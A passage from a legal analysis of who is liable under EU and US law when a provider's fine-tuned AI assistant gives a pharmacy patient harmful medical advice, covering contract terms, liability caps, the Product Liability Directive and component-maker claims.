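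OpenAI's business terms from November 2023 show how a provider can divide the risk. OpenAI promised to defend customers against certain copyright and patent claims, but not claims arising from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI or from the customer's training data. Customers agreed to cover third-party claims about the applications they built. The terms also generally limited liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a pharmacy that spent €20,000 a year and owed a patient €500,000 could recover at most €20,000 from the provider, even if the model caused most of the harm.

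A usage policy can make the customer's position worse. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice of the kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. A pharmacy that let its AI assistant answer without a professional involved would have risked breaking this rule and therefore its contract. Usage policies can also affect duties under the AI Act. When a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original legal provider must normally cooperate and share documentation, unless it clearly ruled out that change beforehand.

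These terms put most of the risk on the customer, which knows less than the provider about how training affects safety. There is a case for this, because the pharmacy chose how to use the model and knows its patients. But only the provider can see why harmless chats might weaken a model's safety training. Courts in some countries, including Germany, review standard terms even between businesses and can strike out a harsh limit on liability.

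### What the patient can claim

The patient never signed these contracts, and under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. The directive covers software, and the patient has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the injury, not that anyone was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products fall under the 1985 directive it replaces, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that one covers software.

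Information as such is not a product, so even under the new directive the defendants could argue that they are not liable because the pharmacy's assistant only gave bad information. In a 2021 case, *Krone*, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer for a column with dangerously wrong health advice. The patient would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice. This seems the better argument, because the assistant generated its answer for this patient, while a newspaper prints the same text for every reader, but no EU court has settled the point.

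The pharmacy is probably liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, and the provider may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. Someone who substantially modifies a product counts as its new manufacturer only if the modification took place outside the original manufacturer's control, which includes performing or authorising the modification. A provider that sells fine-tuning, runs the training and hosts the result would struggle to deny control. If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the companies settle their shares between themselves.

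Hacker and Holweg want to align the AI Act with the directive, so that whoever becomes the legal provider of a modified model also becomes its manufacturer. This would be simpler for businesses, but only if the AI Act's test takes account of risk, as their own test does. Under a test based on computation alone, almost no customer would count as the manufacturer of a customised model. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not cover liability, so a pharmacy far below the one-third threshold can't use them as a defence.

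To establish who caused a harm, Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the starting model and giving it the request that led to the harm. If it answers safely, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. This comparison is useful evidence of cause, but it is weaker evidence of blame because harmless data can also weaken a model, so a safe answer from the starting model may show only that its safety training was fragile. Hacker and Holweg accept that a provider can be liable if it failed to warn customers about known limitations. A case could therefore depend on whether the provider gave the warning that Henderson and colleagues recommended in 2024, that safety training may not survive fine-tuning.

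Under the directive, a court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and if they refuse, it can presume that the product was defective. These powers help the patient less if nobody kept a record of the conversation. The patient can also sue for negligence under Dutch law, but would have to show what the pharmacy or the provider did wrong. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

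### The same case in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but it doesn't give an injured patient a claim. If the pharmacy were in Ohio, the outcome would depend mainly on the contract and state liability law. Courts generally enforce liability caps and indemnities between businesses, so they would tend to uphold the division of risk in the provider's terms.

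American courts have also considered liability for bad information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties settled before a final ruling.

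The claim against Google is the most relevant to sellers of fine-tuning. In many states, a company that supplies a non-defective component isn't liable for the finished product unless it played a substantial part in integrating the component into that product. A provider that only sells access to a standard model can argue that it had no part in designing the pharmacy's product. That argument is harder to make once the provider trains the model on the pharmacy's chats and tests the result.

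HIPAA, the federal law on medical records, is slightly more permissive than the GDPR. The provider would sign an agreement limiting what it may do with the chats, much as a European processor does, but the agreement can allow it to use the data for its own "proper management and administration". That might cover a safety scan, though probably not training a new classifier.

A provider's safety checks can become part of a lawsuit. In many states, a company that takes on a task meant to protect others can be liable if it does the task carelessly and someone relies on it. If a customised model gave a patient dangerous advice about medicines, the patient's lawyer would ask why the provider's test passed the model. Skipping the test would be a poor defence, since the lawyer could then ask why the provider ignored a known risk.
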